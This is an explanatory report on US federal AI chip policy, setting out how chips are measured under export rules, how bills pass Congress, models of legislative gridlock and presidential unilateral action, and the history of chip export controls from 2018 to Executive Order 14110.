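# Federal AI legislation in the United States and the use of executive power over AI chips

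## AI chips, chip registration and the ways Washington makes a rule

The most capable AI systems run on large numbers of specialized chips, and the United States government restricts who may buy those chips abroad. Congress provided the legal basis for these restrictions in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Since then, presidents and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) have made most of the policy on AI chips. Members of Congress have proposed their own chip laws, including laws to register chips with the government, but have struggled to pass them. Chip bills failed in 2025, but three reached the final text of the annual defense bill in December 2026.

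### Why governments regulate chips

Developers need three technical inputs to build an AI system: data, algorithms and *compute*. Compute means the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and the chips that supply it. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it across a border in seconds, but someone has to manufacture, ship and plug in an *AI chip*, a processor built for AI work in data centers.

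*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating AI through hardware on that difference. A large training run often needs thousands of chips in one data center, which makes it hard to hide. NVIDIA's H200 AI chip draws up to 700 watts by the company's specification (NVIDIA, 2023), so ten thousand of them draw up to seven megawatts, excluding cooling. Few organizations can afford such a facility, so a regulator has fewer owners to watch. A government can also keep chips from a particular buyer, and it can estimate computing power by multiplying the number of chips by their known speed. Finally, a small number of firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the production of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so rules on those firms reach most of the world's supply.

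Sastry and colleagues list several limits to the argument. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Some narrow models could do serious harm with little compute, and a rule about large clusters would miss them. Countries and companies that lose access have a reason to smuggle chips or build their own industry. Close monitoring can expose trade secrets and private data, and it gives power to whoever does the monitoring. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest leaving small-scale computing alone, and they disagree among themselves about which of the tools they describe are desirable. Regulating chips is thus a good way to govern the largest AI projects but a poor way to govern small ones.

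### Measuring a chip

A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 1.5 times 2.25. Regulators measure a training run by its total FLOP, and a cluster (a group of chips that work as one machine) by its FLOP per second. For a single chip the export rules use *total processing performance* (TPP), which combines the chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. The formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is:

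TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Manufacturers count each multiply-and-add as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Including it puts chips that work with short and long numbers on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800, where the strictest category of chip control begins. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also fall into that category if its silicon area is small enough.

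For the H200, the datasheet figure is 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A footnote adds "With sparsity", which means that the figure assumes the chip can skip some of the zeros in its data. BIS counts only dense calculations, in which the chip skips nothing. On its datasheet for the older H100, which has the same underlying architecture, NVIDIA puts the speeds without sparsity at half the printed ones. That gives:

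3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second

1,979 × 8 bits = a TPP of 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same result, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. When the results differ, BIS uses the highest. The H200's result is about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

A training run on ten thousand H200s at their dense 16-bit peak would perform about 10^19 FLOP per second, or roughly 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP over thirty days. A real run would get less from the same chips because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for other chips.

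### The policy tools

The main tool so far is the export license, which a company must get from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before it ships a controlled chip to certain destinations. BIS can review applications case by case or under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless the applicant makes the case for approval. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) moved some sales to China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth that NVIDIA lists as 4,800 gigabytes per second. An exporter must also certify, among other things, that it will ship no more than half as many units of the chip to China and Macau as to customers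 in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

Reporting rules can also cover activity inside the United States. They require developers or cloud companies to tell the government when they build a computing cluster above a set speed or train a model using more than a set number of FLOP.

A company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one over the internet, so the government can require cloud providers to check who their customers are, much as banks must. The 2026 rule has a version of this requirement. The buyer in China or Macau must screen its remote users, and the exporter must list any users who are based, or whose parent company is based, in one of eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

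An export license governs the sale of a chip, but the chip can be moved afterward. Location verification is a technical or physical check that a chip is where its owner claims or its export license specifies. As introduced, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that controlled chips have a location verification mechanism before export. License holders would also have to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

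Chip registration requires holders of AI chips to tell the government who has each chip and where it is, and to report transfers. Cotton's bill would create a partial version by allowing the Commerce Department to record the location and current user of each exported chip and to require license holders to supply that information. A full registry would also cover chips that never leave the country. Sastry and colleagues include an international registry among their options. The scope matters politically because a record of exports mostly affects foreign buyers, while a domestic registry affects American companies.

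### How a bill becomes law

Congress could write any of these tools into law. The steps below follow *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

1. Introduction. Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, which then normally goes to the committee that handles its subject. Cotton's bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. This step needs no vote, but a bill that has not become law when the two-year Congress ends is dead.
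2. Committee. The chair chooses which bills get attention, and each committee receives far more than it can take up. It may hold a hearing. At a meeting that members call a markup, they vote on changes, and a simple majority sends the bill to the full chamber.
3. House floor. The majority party's leaders mostly decide what comes up. Most bills go through "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and needs two-thirds of those voting: 290 if all 435 members vote. Otherwise the Rules Committee, where the majority party has nine of the thirteen seats, writes terms of debate for the bill. The House approves the terms and then the bill by simple majority, or 218 if everyone votes.
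4. Senate floor. No rule lets a simple majority end debate on most questions, so senators can hold up a bill by threatening to keep talking (a filibuster). The way past them is *cloture*. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and three-fifths, usually 60 of 100, must agree. At most 30 more hours of consideration follow, and then a simple majority passes the bill. Supporters may need 60 votes once just to bring the bill up and again to finish it. If no senator objects, the Senate can skip all this by unanimous consent.
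5. Agreement between the chambers. Both must pass identical text. Often the second chamber accepts what the first one passed. If not, they trade amendments or appoint a conference committee, where a majority of the negotiators from each chamber must approve the compromise. Each chamber then votes on the compromise by simple majority and cannot amend it. The Senate may need 60 votes again to end debate.
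6. The president. He has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does neither, it becomes law without his signature, unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents him from returning it.
7. Override. Congress can enact a vetoed bill if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber agree, which means 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate at full attendance. This rarely succeeds, so sponsors usually have to satisfy the president before the final vote.

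When the president supports a chip bill, the hardest step is usually getting the 60 Senate votes needed for cloture. If he opposes it, supporters need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, offers a way around some of these obstacles. Members of Congress treat it as a *must-pass bill*, one they have to enact every year, so a chip provision inside it does not need its own floor time, its own 60 votes or its own presidential signature. Senate amendments can usually concern a different subject from the bill, at least until a cloture vote succeeds. House amendments normally have to stay on the subject, but the terms that the Rules Committee writes can waive that requirement. Once the final text comes out of a conference committee, nobody can remove an individual provision on the floor. A senator who dislikes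 the chip section has to accept it or vote against the whole defense bill, and the president has to accept it or veto the whole bill. But the negotiators can also drop a provision before the text is final, and its supporters then have to accept the bill without it or vote against the whole bill.

ECRA itself became law this way. President Trump signed it on August 13, 2018, as part of the defense bill for fiscal year 2019.

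### Statutes, executive orders and agency rules

A statute is a law that has passed through the steps above. It is the slowest of the three instruments to make and the hardest to undo, because repealing it takes another statute. A president cannot do it alone, as the Congressional Research Service explained in an analysis that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summarized in FAS's *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*

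An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an agency official or other executive officer usually writes a draft, the White House budget office circulates it to other agencies, and Justice Department lawyers review it before the president signs. Drafts commonly go through at least three rounds of comments. This procedure comes from an order that President Kennedy issued in 1962, but a president who ignores it faces no legal consequence, so an order can appear very quickly. To have legal force, an order needs a source of power in the Constitution or a statute. The same president or any successor can revoke an order immediately, and Congress can cancel its legal effect if the power came from Congress.

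An agency rule is a binding regulation that an agency issues under authority from a statute. The agency ordinarily publishes a proposal, typically takes comments for at least 30 days, answers the significant ones and publishes a final rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021). Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) says an agency must generally follow the same procedure to repeal a rule as to issue one. That gives most rules some protection against a change of president. Congress can also amend or repeal a rule by passing a law.

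Chip rules are an exception because ECRA exempts BIS from the duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments. The January 2026 rule on the H200 took effect the day it was published, and a February 2025 correction to the chip controls took effect three days before it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. BIS can presumably withdraw such rules just as fast. A chip rule binds companies like any other regulation, but an administration can make and unmake it at a speed closer to that of an executive order. Courts can strike down any of the three instruments if the government exceeded its powers in making them.

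### Who held power from 2021 to 2027

The practical effect of the vote thresholds depends on which party holds the seats. *Divided government* is a period when the president's party does not control both the House and the Senate.

| Period | President | House | Senate | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to January 2023 | Joe Biden, Democrat | Democratic | Democratic (50–50, with the vice president breaking ties) | Unified |
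| January 2023 to January 2025 | Joe Biden, Democrat | Republican | Democratic | Divided |
| January 2025 to January 2027 | Donald Trump, Republican | Republican | Republican | Unified |
| From January 2027 | Donald Trump, Republican | Democratic | Democratic | Divided |

The last row reflects the November 2026 elections. Democrats had won 258 House seats by November 22, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* (2026). They will have 56 Senate seats, including those of two senators who caucus with the party, according to the Associated Press count reported in Hanson's *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (2026). That leaves them four votes short of cloture. They would need 11 more votes in the Senate and 32 more in the House to override a veto at full attendance.

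## Why bills stall and when presidents act alone

A majority of Congress can agree on a policy and still fail to enact it, because a filibuster or a veto raises the number of votes needed to pass a bill. Political scientists have worked out which policies those higher thresholds protect from change. They have also tested the popular idea that presidents issue more orders when Congress is stuck, with mixed results.

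### The pivotal politics model

The best-known model of gridlock comes from Keith Krehbiel, a political scientist at Stanford. His *Pivotal Politics* (1998) argues that the decisive vote on a bill is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, and that the vote that completes a simple majority matters much less.

He places the members of Congress on a line. Each member's position, or *ideal point*, is the policy that member likes best, and of any two policies, the member prefers the one closer to that point. A member therefore votes for a bill only if it is closer than the *status quo*, the policy that stays in force if nothing passes. In the model, according to lecture slides from the University of Georgia, the median legislator, who has half the chamber on each side, proposes a bill, which may then face a filibuster, a veto and an override vote, in that order.

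In a hypothetical Senate, positions on chip exports range from 0 (no controls) to 100 (a complete ban). Senator 1 is at 1, senator 2 is at 2, and so on up to senator 100. The median senator is at about 50, and the president is at 80. The example ignores the House for now.

If senators are ranked from 1 to 100 by how strongly they support controls, the 60 votes needed to tighten controls would most likely come from senators 41 to 100. Senator 41, the least supportive of those 60, is the *filibuster pivot*. This president would veto a bill to loosen controls, so that bill needs 67 votes, from senators 1 to 67. Senator 67 is the *veto pivot*. If current policy lies between the positions that senators 41 and 67 prefer, senator 41 rejects any tightening and senator 67 rejects any loosening, so no bill can pass. That range is the *gridlock interval*.

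If the current policy is 36, the sponsors cannot move it to the median senator's preferred 50, because senator 41 is five points from 36 and gains nothing from a bill at 46 or above. They settle for 45, which passes with exactly 60 votes. If the current policy is 45, a bill at 50 wins the votes of senators 48 and above, 53 in all, and falls seven short of cloture, although the president would have signed it. If the current policy is 65, a bill to loosen it to 56 gets the 60 votes for cloture, but the president prefers 65 and vetoes it, and its supporters are seven votes short of an override.

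### What an election changes

If voters replace the president with one at 20 and the Senate stays the same, the gridlock interval moves from 41–67 to 34–60. The new president vetoes bills that tighten controls, so those bills need 67 votes, from senators 34 to 100. Bills that loosen controls need only the 60 votes for cloture, from senators 1 to 60.

| Current policy | With a president at 80 | With a president at 20 |
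|---|---|---|
| 30 | Moves to 50 | Moves to 37, over a veto |
| 36 | Moves to 45 | No change |
| 45 | No change | No change |
| 65 | No change | Moves to 56 |

A new president makes some policies possible to change and others impossible, while a policy near the middle of the chamber stays where it is under both the old president and the new one. MIT OpenCourseWare slides on the model use family leave as their example of gridlock. President George H. W. Bush vetoed bills that guaranteed workers unpaid leave, and Congress could not override him. President Clinton signed such a bill within weeks of taking office in 1993.

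A Senate election matters in the model only if it moves a pivot. If the president is again at 80 and the ten senators at 36 to 45 lose to newcomers at 70, the filibuster pivot moves from 41 to 51, and a policy at 45 that nobody could change before can now move to 56. If senators 1 to 10 instead lose to newcomers at 30, neither pivot moves, even though a tenth of the Senate has turned over. Party control is not part of the calculation. Two seats can give a party the majority and every committee chair, but in this evenly spaced chamber they shift a pivot by only a couple of points.

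Adding the House usually makes change harder. If the House median were at 35, the House would refuse to tighten a policy at 36, and the gridlock interval under the president at 80 would widen to 35–67.

### Evidence on divided government

Krehbiel's model implies that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. *Divided We Govern* (Mayhew 2005) found that the number of important laws and the number of highly publicized investigations of the executive branch differed little between unified and divided government, although many politicians and commentators had blamed divided government for gridlock. The book covers every Congress from 1946 to 2002, extending a study that originally ended in 1990. A law counted as important if journalists at the time or policy specialists later judged it so.

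Howell, Adler and colleagues found that divided government reduced the number of landmark laws. In *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, they sorted all 17,663 public laws of the period into four levels of significance. They argue that Mayhew missed the effect because he combined series of laws that behaved differently over time. Benjamin Schneer, whose work is covered in the Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns*, studied the question back to 1789 and also found a reduction, but of only a few landmark laws each term. Divided government probably does prevent some major laws, but far too few to account for most failed bills.

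Counts of laws have a further weakness. Ten important laws would be a good record for a Congress that faced twelve big problems and a poor one if it faced forty. In Brookings' *Polarized We Govern*, the political scientist Sarah Binder therefore measures gridlock as a share of the agenda:

gridlock = salient issues left unresolved ÷ all salient issues

She counts an issue as salient, and so part of the agenda, if *The New York Times* ran at least four unsigned editorials on it during a given Congress, whichever side the paper took. She then uses news coverage and congressional documents to decide whether Congress and the president acted, according to Brookings' *3 Charts that Capture the Rise in Congressional Gridlock*. If 15 of 20 salient issues remain unresolved, gridlock is 75 percent. Her series rose for half a century and ended at roughly that level in 2012. The measure depends on one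 newspaper's judgment, so a technical chip bill that failed without drawing four editorials would not count as a failure.

In *Going Nowhere*, an earlier Brookings article, Binder also examined the causes of gridlock by simulating how it would change if each possible cause went from low to high while the others stayed fixed. Divided government and ideological distance between the House and the Senate both increased gridlock. The chambers can differ ideologically even when one party controls both, because senators represent whole states and serve six-year terms, while all House members face the voters every two years.

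*Nonparty Government* finds that today's disciplined majorities are no better than earlier, looser ones at enacting the agendas they campaign on. Jones (2001), in *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock*, studied polarization together with the number of seats each party holds. The combination matters because a united majority of 60 senators can pass a bill alone, but a united majority of 53 needs seven votes from an opposing party that is also united.

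### Causes the model leaves out

In Krehbiel's model the median legislator can always get a vote on a bill, but in Congress committee chairs and party leaders can block that vote. A chair at 25 on the invented line would want to shelve a bill that moved policy from 30 to 50, even if 60 senators and the president favored it. *Stalemate in the States* tested the effect of this gatekeeping power by comparing state legislatures that give it to the majority party with those that do not. Gatekeeping slowed policy change significantly, even among legislatures where the pivots were equally far apart.

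Lobbying also gives some people more influence than their number of votes suggests. Imagine a chip rule that costs one manufacturer $1 billion a year and is worth $5 a year to each of 330 million Americans. The public gains $1.65 billion a year, but hardly anyone calls a senator over $5, while the company can sensibly spend millions of dollars on lobbyists. Organized groups can also kill a bill that would leave them better off than the status quo. Using immigration policy as an example, Foster (2019), in *Intra Party Competition and Presidential Unilateral Action*, describes groups that persuade their allies in Congress to abandon a compromise with an opposing president, in the hope that a future unified government will pass something better. The president may then act alone, and everyone may end up worse off than under the compromise.

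Placing legislators on a single line also hides splits within parties. Two senators from the same party might agree completely about chip exports but disagree about a registry that covers American data centers. A sponsor who adds the registry to an export bill can gain one senator's vote and lose the other's, which their positions on exports would not have predicted.

Bills also stall for lack of floor time. Cloture is slow, so Senate leaders take up few of the bills that could pass. Senators also use delay as a bargaining tool. LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock* gives the example of Senate Democrats in the late 1990s, who repeatedly filibustered other business to get campaign finance reform onto the floor. A chip bill with 60 supporters can fail because of an unrelated dispute or because Senate leaders never bring it to the floor.

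### How a president can get around Congress

These obstacles protect existing policy, whoever created it. *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell, 1999) bases its theory of the presidency on this point. A president who can change policy without a new law acts first, and Congress must then overcome its own obstacles to reverse the change.

In the invented Senate, the president is at 80 and current policy is at 30. If Congress legislates, policy moves to 50. But if an old statute lets the president set the controls himself, he can move policy to 67. Senator 67 then has his or her ideal policy and will not help override a veto, so Congress cannot bring it back down. If the president goes to 80, however, senators 1 to 67 prefer a bill at 55 and have enough votes to override him. So he does best by stopping at 67. Moe and Howell use a simpler version with no filibuster and also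 conclude that the power to act alone is valuable, but that a president who uses it too boldly can lose.

They think a model like this understates the president's advantage because it treats Congress as able to respond instantly. Reversing an order takes the same committee work, floor time and bargaining as any other bill. Members also tend to judge an order by what it does for their constituents. A senator who likes a new chip rule has little reason to fight it just because Congress should have written it. The risk to the president is greatest when an order hurts a well-organized group with allies in many districts.

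Congress could avoid the problem by writing narrow statutes. Moe and Howell give six reasons why legislators may prefer broad ones:

- They share the president's goals.
- They depend on the executive branch's expertise.
- They want to avoid a divisive decision and leave the responsibility to someone else.
- They agree only on the outline of a policy.
- The subject is complex and changes too fast for a detailed law.
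- The policy needs speed, flexibility or secrecy.

Moe and Howell expect most of these conditions to arise more often in foreign than in domestic policy. Export controls on AI chips fit the theory well, since they deal with foreign buyers and products that manufacturers replace every year or two. When legislators do want to limit a president's power, he can veto the bill or bargain for looser wording. They cite an estimate that Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of vetoes.

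*Power without Persuasion* (Howell, 2003) gives many examples of presidents who acted after Congress had not. After congressional efforts to send young Americans abroad to do charitable work failed three years in a row, President Kennedy created the Peace Corps himself and paid for it from discretionary funds. In the summer of 1998, days after the Senate abandoned a major tobacco bill, President Clinton restricted smoking in buildings that the executive branch owned or leased and told agencies to track teenage smoking. His orders were much narrower than the bill, as is common when presidents act alone. The examples also include only cases where the president acted, and nobody keeps a comparable list of cases where a bill failed and the president gave up.

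### Does deadlock produce more executive orders?

Most studies of the period since the Second World War have found either that presidents issue fewer executive orders under divided government or that there is no clear difference. If presidents use orders to get around a hostile Congress, they should issue more of them then.

In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, Bolton and Thrower (2015) counted annual executive orders from 1905 to 2013, leaving out ceremonial ones such as those creating flags or seals. After adjusting for differences between presidents and for war, inflation, federal spending and the stage of a presidency, they found that presidents issued 55 percent more orders under divided government than under unified government from 1905 to 1944, but 10 percent fewer from 1945 to 2013.

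They attribute the reversal to Congress's ability to do its own work. In 1914 the committees of both chambers had slightly more than 300 staff members between them, and Congress often borrowed experts from the agencies it was supposed to oversee. Committees now have over 3,000. A Congress with its own experts can write detailed laws that leave an opposing president less room, and it can find out what he does with that room. Bolton and Thrower checked this by letting the effect of divided government vary with the size of committee staffs, *S*. In their estimates, divided government multiplies the expected number of orders by:

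e^(1.68 − 0.24 × ln *S*)

By this estimate, presidents issue about 36 percent more orders under divided government than under unified government when there are 300 staff members, and about 21 percent fewer when there are 3,000. The effect changes direction at around 1,100 staff members.

The evidence for the early period is thin, because only six of its forty years had divided government. Bolton and Thrower got the same result when they replaced party control with the ideological distance between the president and Congress, which varies much more. The later drop is small, and it falls just short of statistical significance if the second period starts in 1946 or 1947 instead of 1945.

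Congress can also restrain a president without passing a law, by attaching conditions to an agency's budget or holding up his nominees. In *The Elusive Search for Presidential Power*, Chiou and Rothenberg (2014) tested competing models of what limits a president's discretion against the number of significant executive orders from 1947 to 2002. They rated each order's significance by combining the judgments of many sources. The model in which political parties limit the president fitted best. Chiou and Rothenberg conclude that presidents often choose orders the majority party in Congress will accept, and that orders are a poor way around gridlock, especially under divided government.

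Both studies count only documents titled "executive order", so they miss instructions that presidents give in memoranda, which have similar legal force and attract less attention. President Obama's program to shield people brought to the country as children from deportation, for example, was created by a Department of Homeland Security memorandum. Kaufman and Rogowski, in *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism* (2023), collected 33,921 directives of all kinds from 1946 to 2020 and used software trained on earlier ratings to identify the significant ones. Executive orders and proclamations made up 68 percent of significant directives under unified government and 58 percent under divided government. The rest were memoranda and other less visible documents. With controls for economic and political conditions, divided government was associated with about 25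 percent more significant directives in total.

That result partly supports the popular claim. Presidents facing a hostile Congress do seem to act alone more often, but in less visible ways that a count of executive orders will miss. Kaufman and Rogowski describe this as an association, and their data cannot show how often a president wanted to act but held back.

A bigger problem with using these studies to judge the claim about deadlock is that they measure which party controls Congress, and Krehbiel's model shows that Congress can deadlock whichever party is in control. Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019) address deadlock more directly in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems*. They argue that executives are freer to act alone when the parties are far apart and the majority is small, because the legislature then cannot retaliate. In that account,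 deadlock protects an order after a president issues it, whether or not a failed bill prompted it. *Anticipating Unilateralism* (2020) describes presidents who said they would act if Congress did not, and then did, but it also cites research in which presidents who did well in Congress issued more orders, partly because new laws need orders to carry them out.

These studies also leave a gap on AI chips, because they count presidential directives and most chip policy takes the form of agency rules. Their statistics can suggest what to look for in the history of chip policy, but they cannot establish what caused those policies.

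### Three hypotheses

Suppose a chip bill fails and the executive branch then issues a rule on the same subject. At least three explanations could fit.

| Hypothesis | What happens | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Congress tries to legislate and fails, so the president fills the gap | The president supported the bill, and his action came after its failure and did similar things | He acted before Congress had considered a bill, or he opposed the bill |
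| Delegation | An earlier law gave the executive broad power, and officials use it whatever Congress is doing | Officials act under both unified and divided government, and stop where the old law stops | Officials leave the power unused until a bill fails |
| Presidential preference | The president wants to set the policy himself, so he resists bills that would bind him and acts alone | The White House lobbies against a bill before it fails, and the bill advances once the objections end | The bill fails despite the president's active support |

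More than one of these explanations can be true. A president who acts under a statute needs Congress to have delegated some power to him, and either deadlock or his own preferences may explain why he uses it when he does. Party control alone cannot show which explanations apply, since chip bills fared so differently in 2025 and 2026 under the same unified government.

Deadlock and presidential preference are the hardest pair to tell apart, because a president can cause the deadlock. In the invented Senate with a president at 80, the bill to move policy from 45 to 50 had his support and 53 votes, but a filibuster killed it. If he then tightened the controls himself, he would be doing what Congress had failed to do. The bill to move policy from 65 to 56 had 60 votes, but he vetoed it. In a real Congress, he might not need to use the veto, because sponsors who expect one often drop the bill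 first. The roll-call record would then look the same as if the bill had run out of time, so telling the two cases apart would require evidence of what the president and his staff told members of Congress, and when.

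## 2018 to January 2025: an export law and the rules built on it

ECRA is the kind of broad, older law that the delegation hypothesis depends on. From August 2018 to January 2025, the first Trump administration and then the Biden administration used it to restrict chip exports without needing another statute. President Biden relied on two other laws, one from 1950 and one from 1977, for actions ECRA did not cover.

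### A new export law inside a defense bill

The previous export law, the Export Administration Act, lapsed in 1994 because Congress could not agree on a renewal. Presidents kept its rules in force with yearly executive orders under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), according to Export Law Blog. IEEPA, passed in 1977, lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. Apart from a short renewal that ended in 2001, this arrangement lasted until 2018.

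Concern about technology reaching China was a main motive for changing export controls, according to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*. Hogan Lovells' *Export control reform 2.0* (2018) describes the resulting legislation as bipartisan. Negotiators put ECRA into the defense bill for fiscal 2019, together with a law that tightened reviews of foreign investment. They released the final text on July 23, 2018, in the conference report on the defense bill, which Covington's *Export Control Reform Act Is Finalized in Congress* (2018) called must-pass. Congress finished work on the bill on August 1, according to ML Strategies' *President Signs Legislation Reforming CFIUS & Export Controls* (2018). The House had voted 359–54 and the Senate 87–10, but those votes were on the whole defense bill, so they are weak evidence of how ECRA would have done alone.

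Most of ECRA kept the existing system and gave it a permanent legal basis, as Steptoe's *We Finally Have An Export Control Statute* explains. Commerce can decide which commercial goods with military uses need an export license, and for which destinations. It can also restrict some goods made abroad with American technology and some work that Americans do for foreign weapons programs. The statute sets no performance threshold for chips. Congress asked for an annual report that covers the controls' effect on American technological leadership, but it shielded BIS's decisions from most court review.

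The main new element was a process for controlling "emerging and foundational technologies", which includes a public comment period. BIS later chose a different way to control AI chips, though they would seem an obvious candidate for this process.

The first Trump administration mostly used export controls against named companies. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. In June 2019 it added five Chinese organizations involved in supercomputing, and in 2020 it cut off the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei from many chips that foreign factories made with American tools. The Biden administration added seven more Chinese supercomputing organizations in April 2021. A buyer can get around the list by setting up a new company.

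### The October 2022 chip controls

In August 2022 the government told NVIDIA to stop selling its A100 and H100 chips to customers in China without a license, the South China Morning Post reported. On October 7 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended this restriction to the whole industry in a public rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which covered AI chips, computers containing them, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its population. Most applications to send the chips to China faced a presumption of denial.

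A chip needed a license if it met both of these conditions:

- Its total processing performance (TPP), as BIS later named the measure, was 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The second condition was there because a large training run splits its work among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. A fast chip with slow connections is less useful in a big cluster.

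The rule also applied to chips made outside the United States if American technology went into them. Without that provision, it would have missed much of the market, since NVIDIA designs its chips in California and has them made in Taiwan.

BIS chose not to use ECRA's process for emerging technologies, writing that the need was too urgent for the comment period the process requires. It instead issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. The controls on chipmaking equipment took effect the same day, the limits on Americans' support for advanced chipmaking in China on October 12, and the AI chip and supercomputer controls on October 21.

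Companies complained about this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) answered 43 comments a year later. Some asked for consultation before rules of this size, and one said that BIS had not seemed ready to explain its own rule. BIS replied that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, and that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. One commenter was a member of Congress, who passed on a constituent's complaint that the rule was too broad, and so took part in the most important chip policy of the period in the same way as any company or citizen.

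The deadlock hypothesis fits this rule poorly, because one party controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, and no major bill to restrict AI chip exports had failed. BIS issued the rule under power it already had.

### NVIDIA's China chips and the October 2023 revision

NVIDIA responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for Chinese customers. By NVIDIA's specifications, the A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions. The A800 has the same TPP but exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second, which took it outside the rule. NVIDIA later modified the H100 in much the same way to make the H800. Both products were legal, but CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, notes that BIS believed such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the banned ones.

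On October 17, 2023, BIS dropped the connection speed from the test and added *performance density*:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

The area includes only the parts of the chip that do calculations and that use modern, three-dimensional transistors. Density is a rough sign of how advanced a chip is. BIS wanted to catch weaker chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers, but a simple TPP limit of 1,600 would also have caught old data center products. For data center chips going to China, the new test worked like this:

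| TPP and performance density | What the exporter had to do |
|---|---|
| TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with density of at least 5.92 | Apply for a license, which BIS would presume to deny |
| TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer |
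| Anything lower | Nothing under the AI chip controls |

A hypothetical data center chip with a TPP of 2,000 needs a license if its area is 300 square millimeters, which gives it a density of 6.7. At 500 square millimeters, the density is 4.0 and the exporter must notify BIS. At 700 square millimeters, the density is 2.9 and neither is required. A designer can therefore avoid the restrictions by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but this makes the chip more expensive to produce. Putting several small chips on one circuit board does not help, because BIS adds up their performance.

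BIS regulated gaming chips less strictly. The rule covered them only if their TPP was 4,800 or more, and even then companies exporting them to China only had to give notice.

The revision also extended the license requirement from China and Macau to 43 more countries, many of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS would usually approve sales there unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. According to CSET, BIS would probably refuse an H100 shipment to Saudi Arabia if the customer were a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, but approve it for a subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud.

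Most of the rule was due to take effect after 30 days. But within a week, according to Fortune (2023), the government told NVIDIA that the restrictions applied immediately to five of its products, including the A800 and H800. BIS cited ECRA as its authority, as it had in 2022.

Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) interpreted the revision as a warning to chip designers that high-performance products for China weren't worth making, because BIS would eventually restrict them too. NVIDIA still made another chip for China, the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 line, and a density of about 2.9. ECRA let BIS make rules fast enough to close a loophole in a year, but NVIDIA could design a new product about as quickly.

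The revision also did not stop Chinese companies that could not buy H100s from renting them through cloud providers, including American ones. BIS asked for comments on what to do about that.

### Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a long order on AI. Most of it covered subjects other than compute, such as civil rights and the government's own use of AI. Section 4.2 dealt with compute, and it applied to companies in the United States even if they exported nothing.

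The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, powerful AI models that could be seriously misused. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

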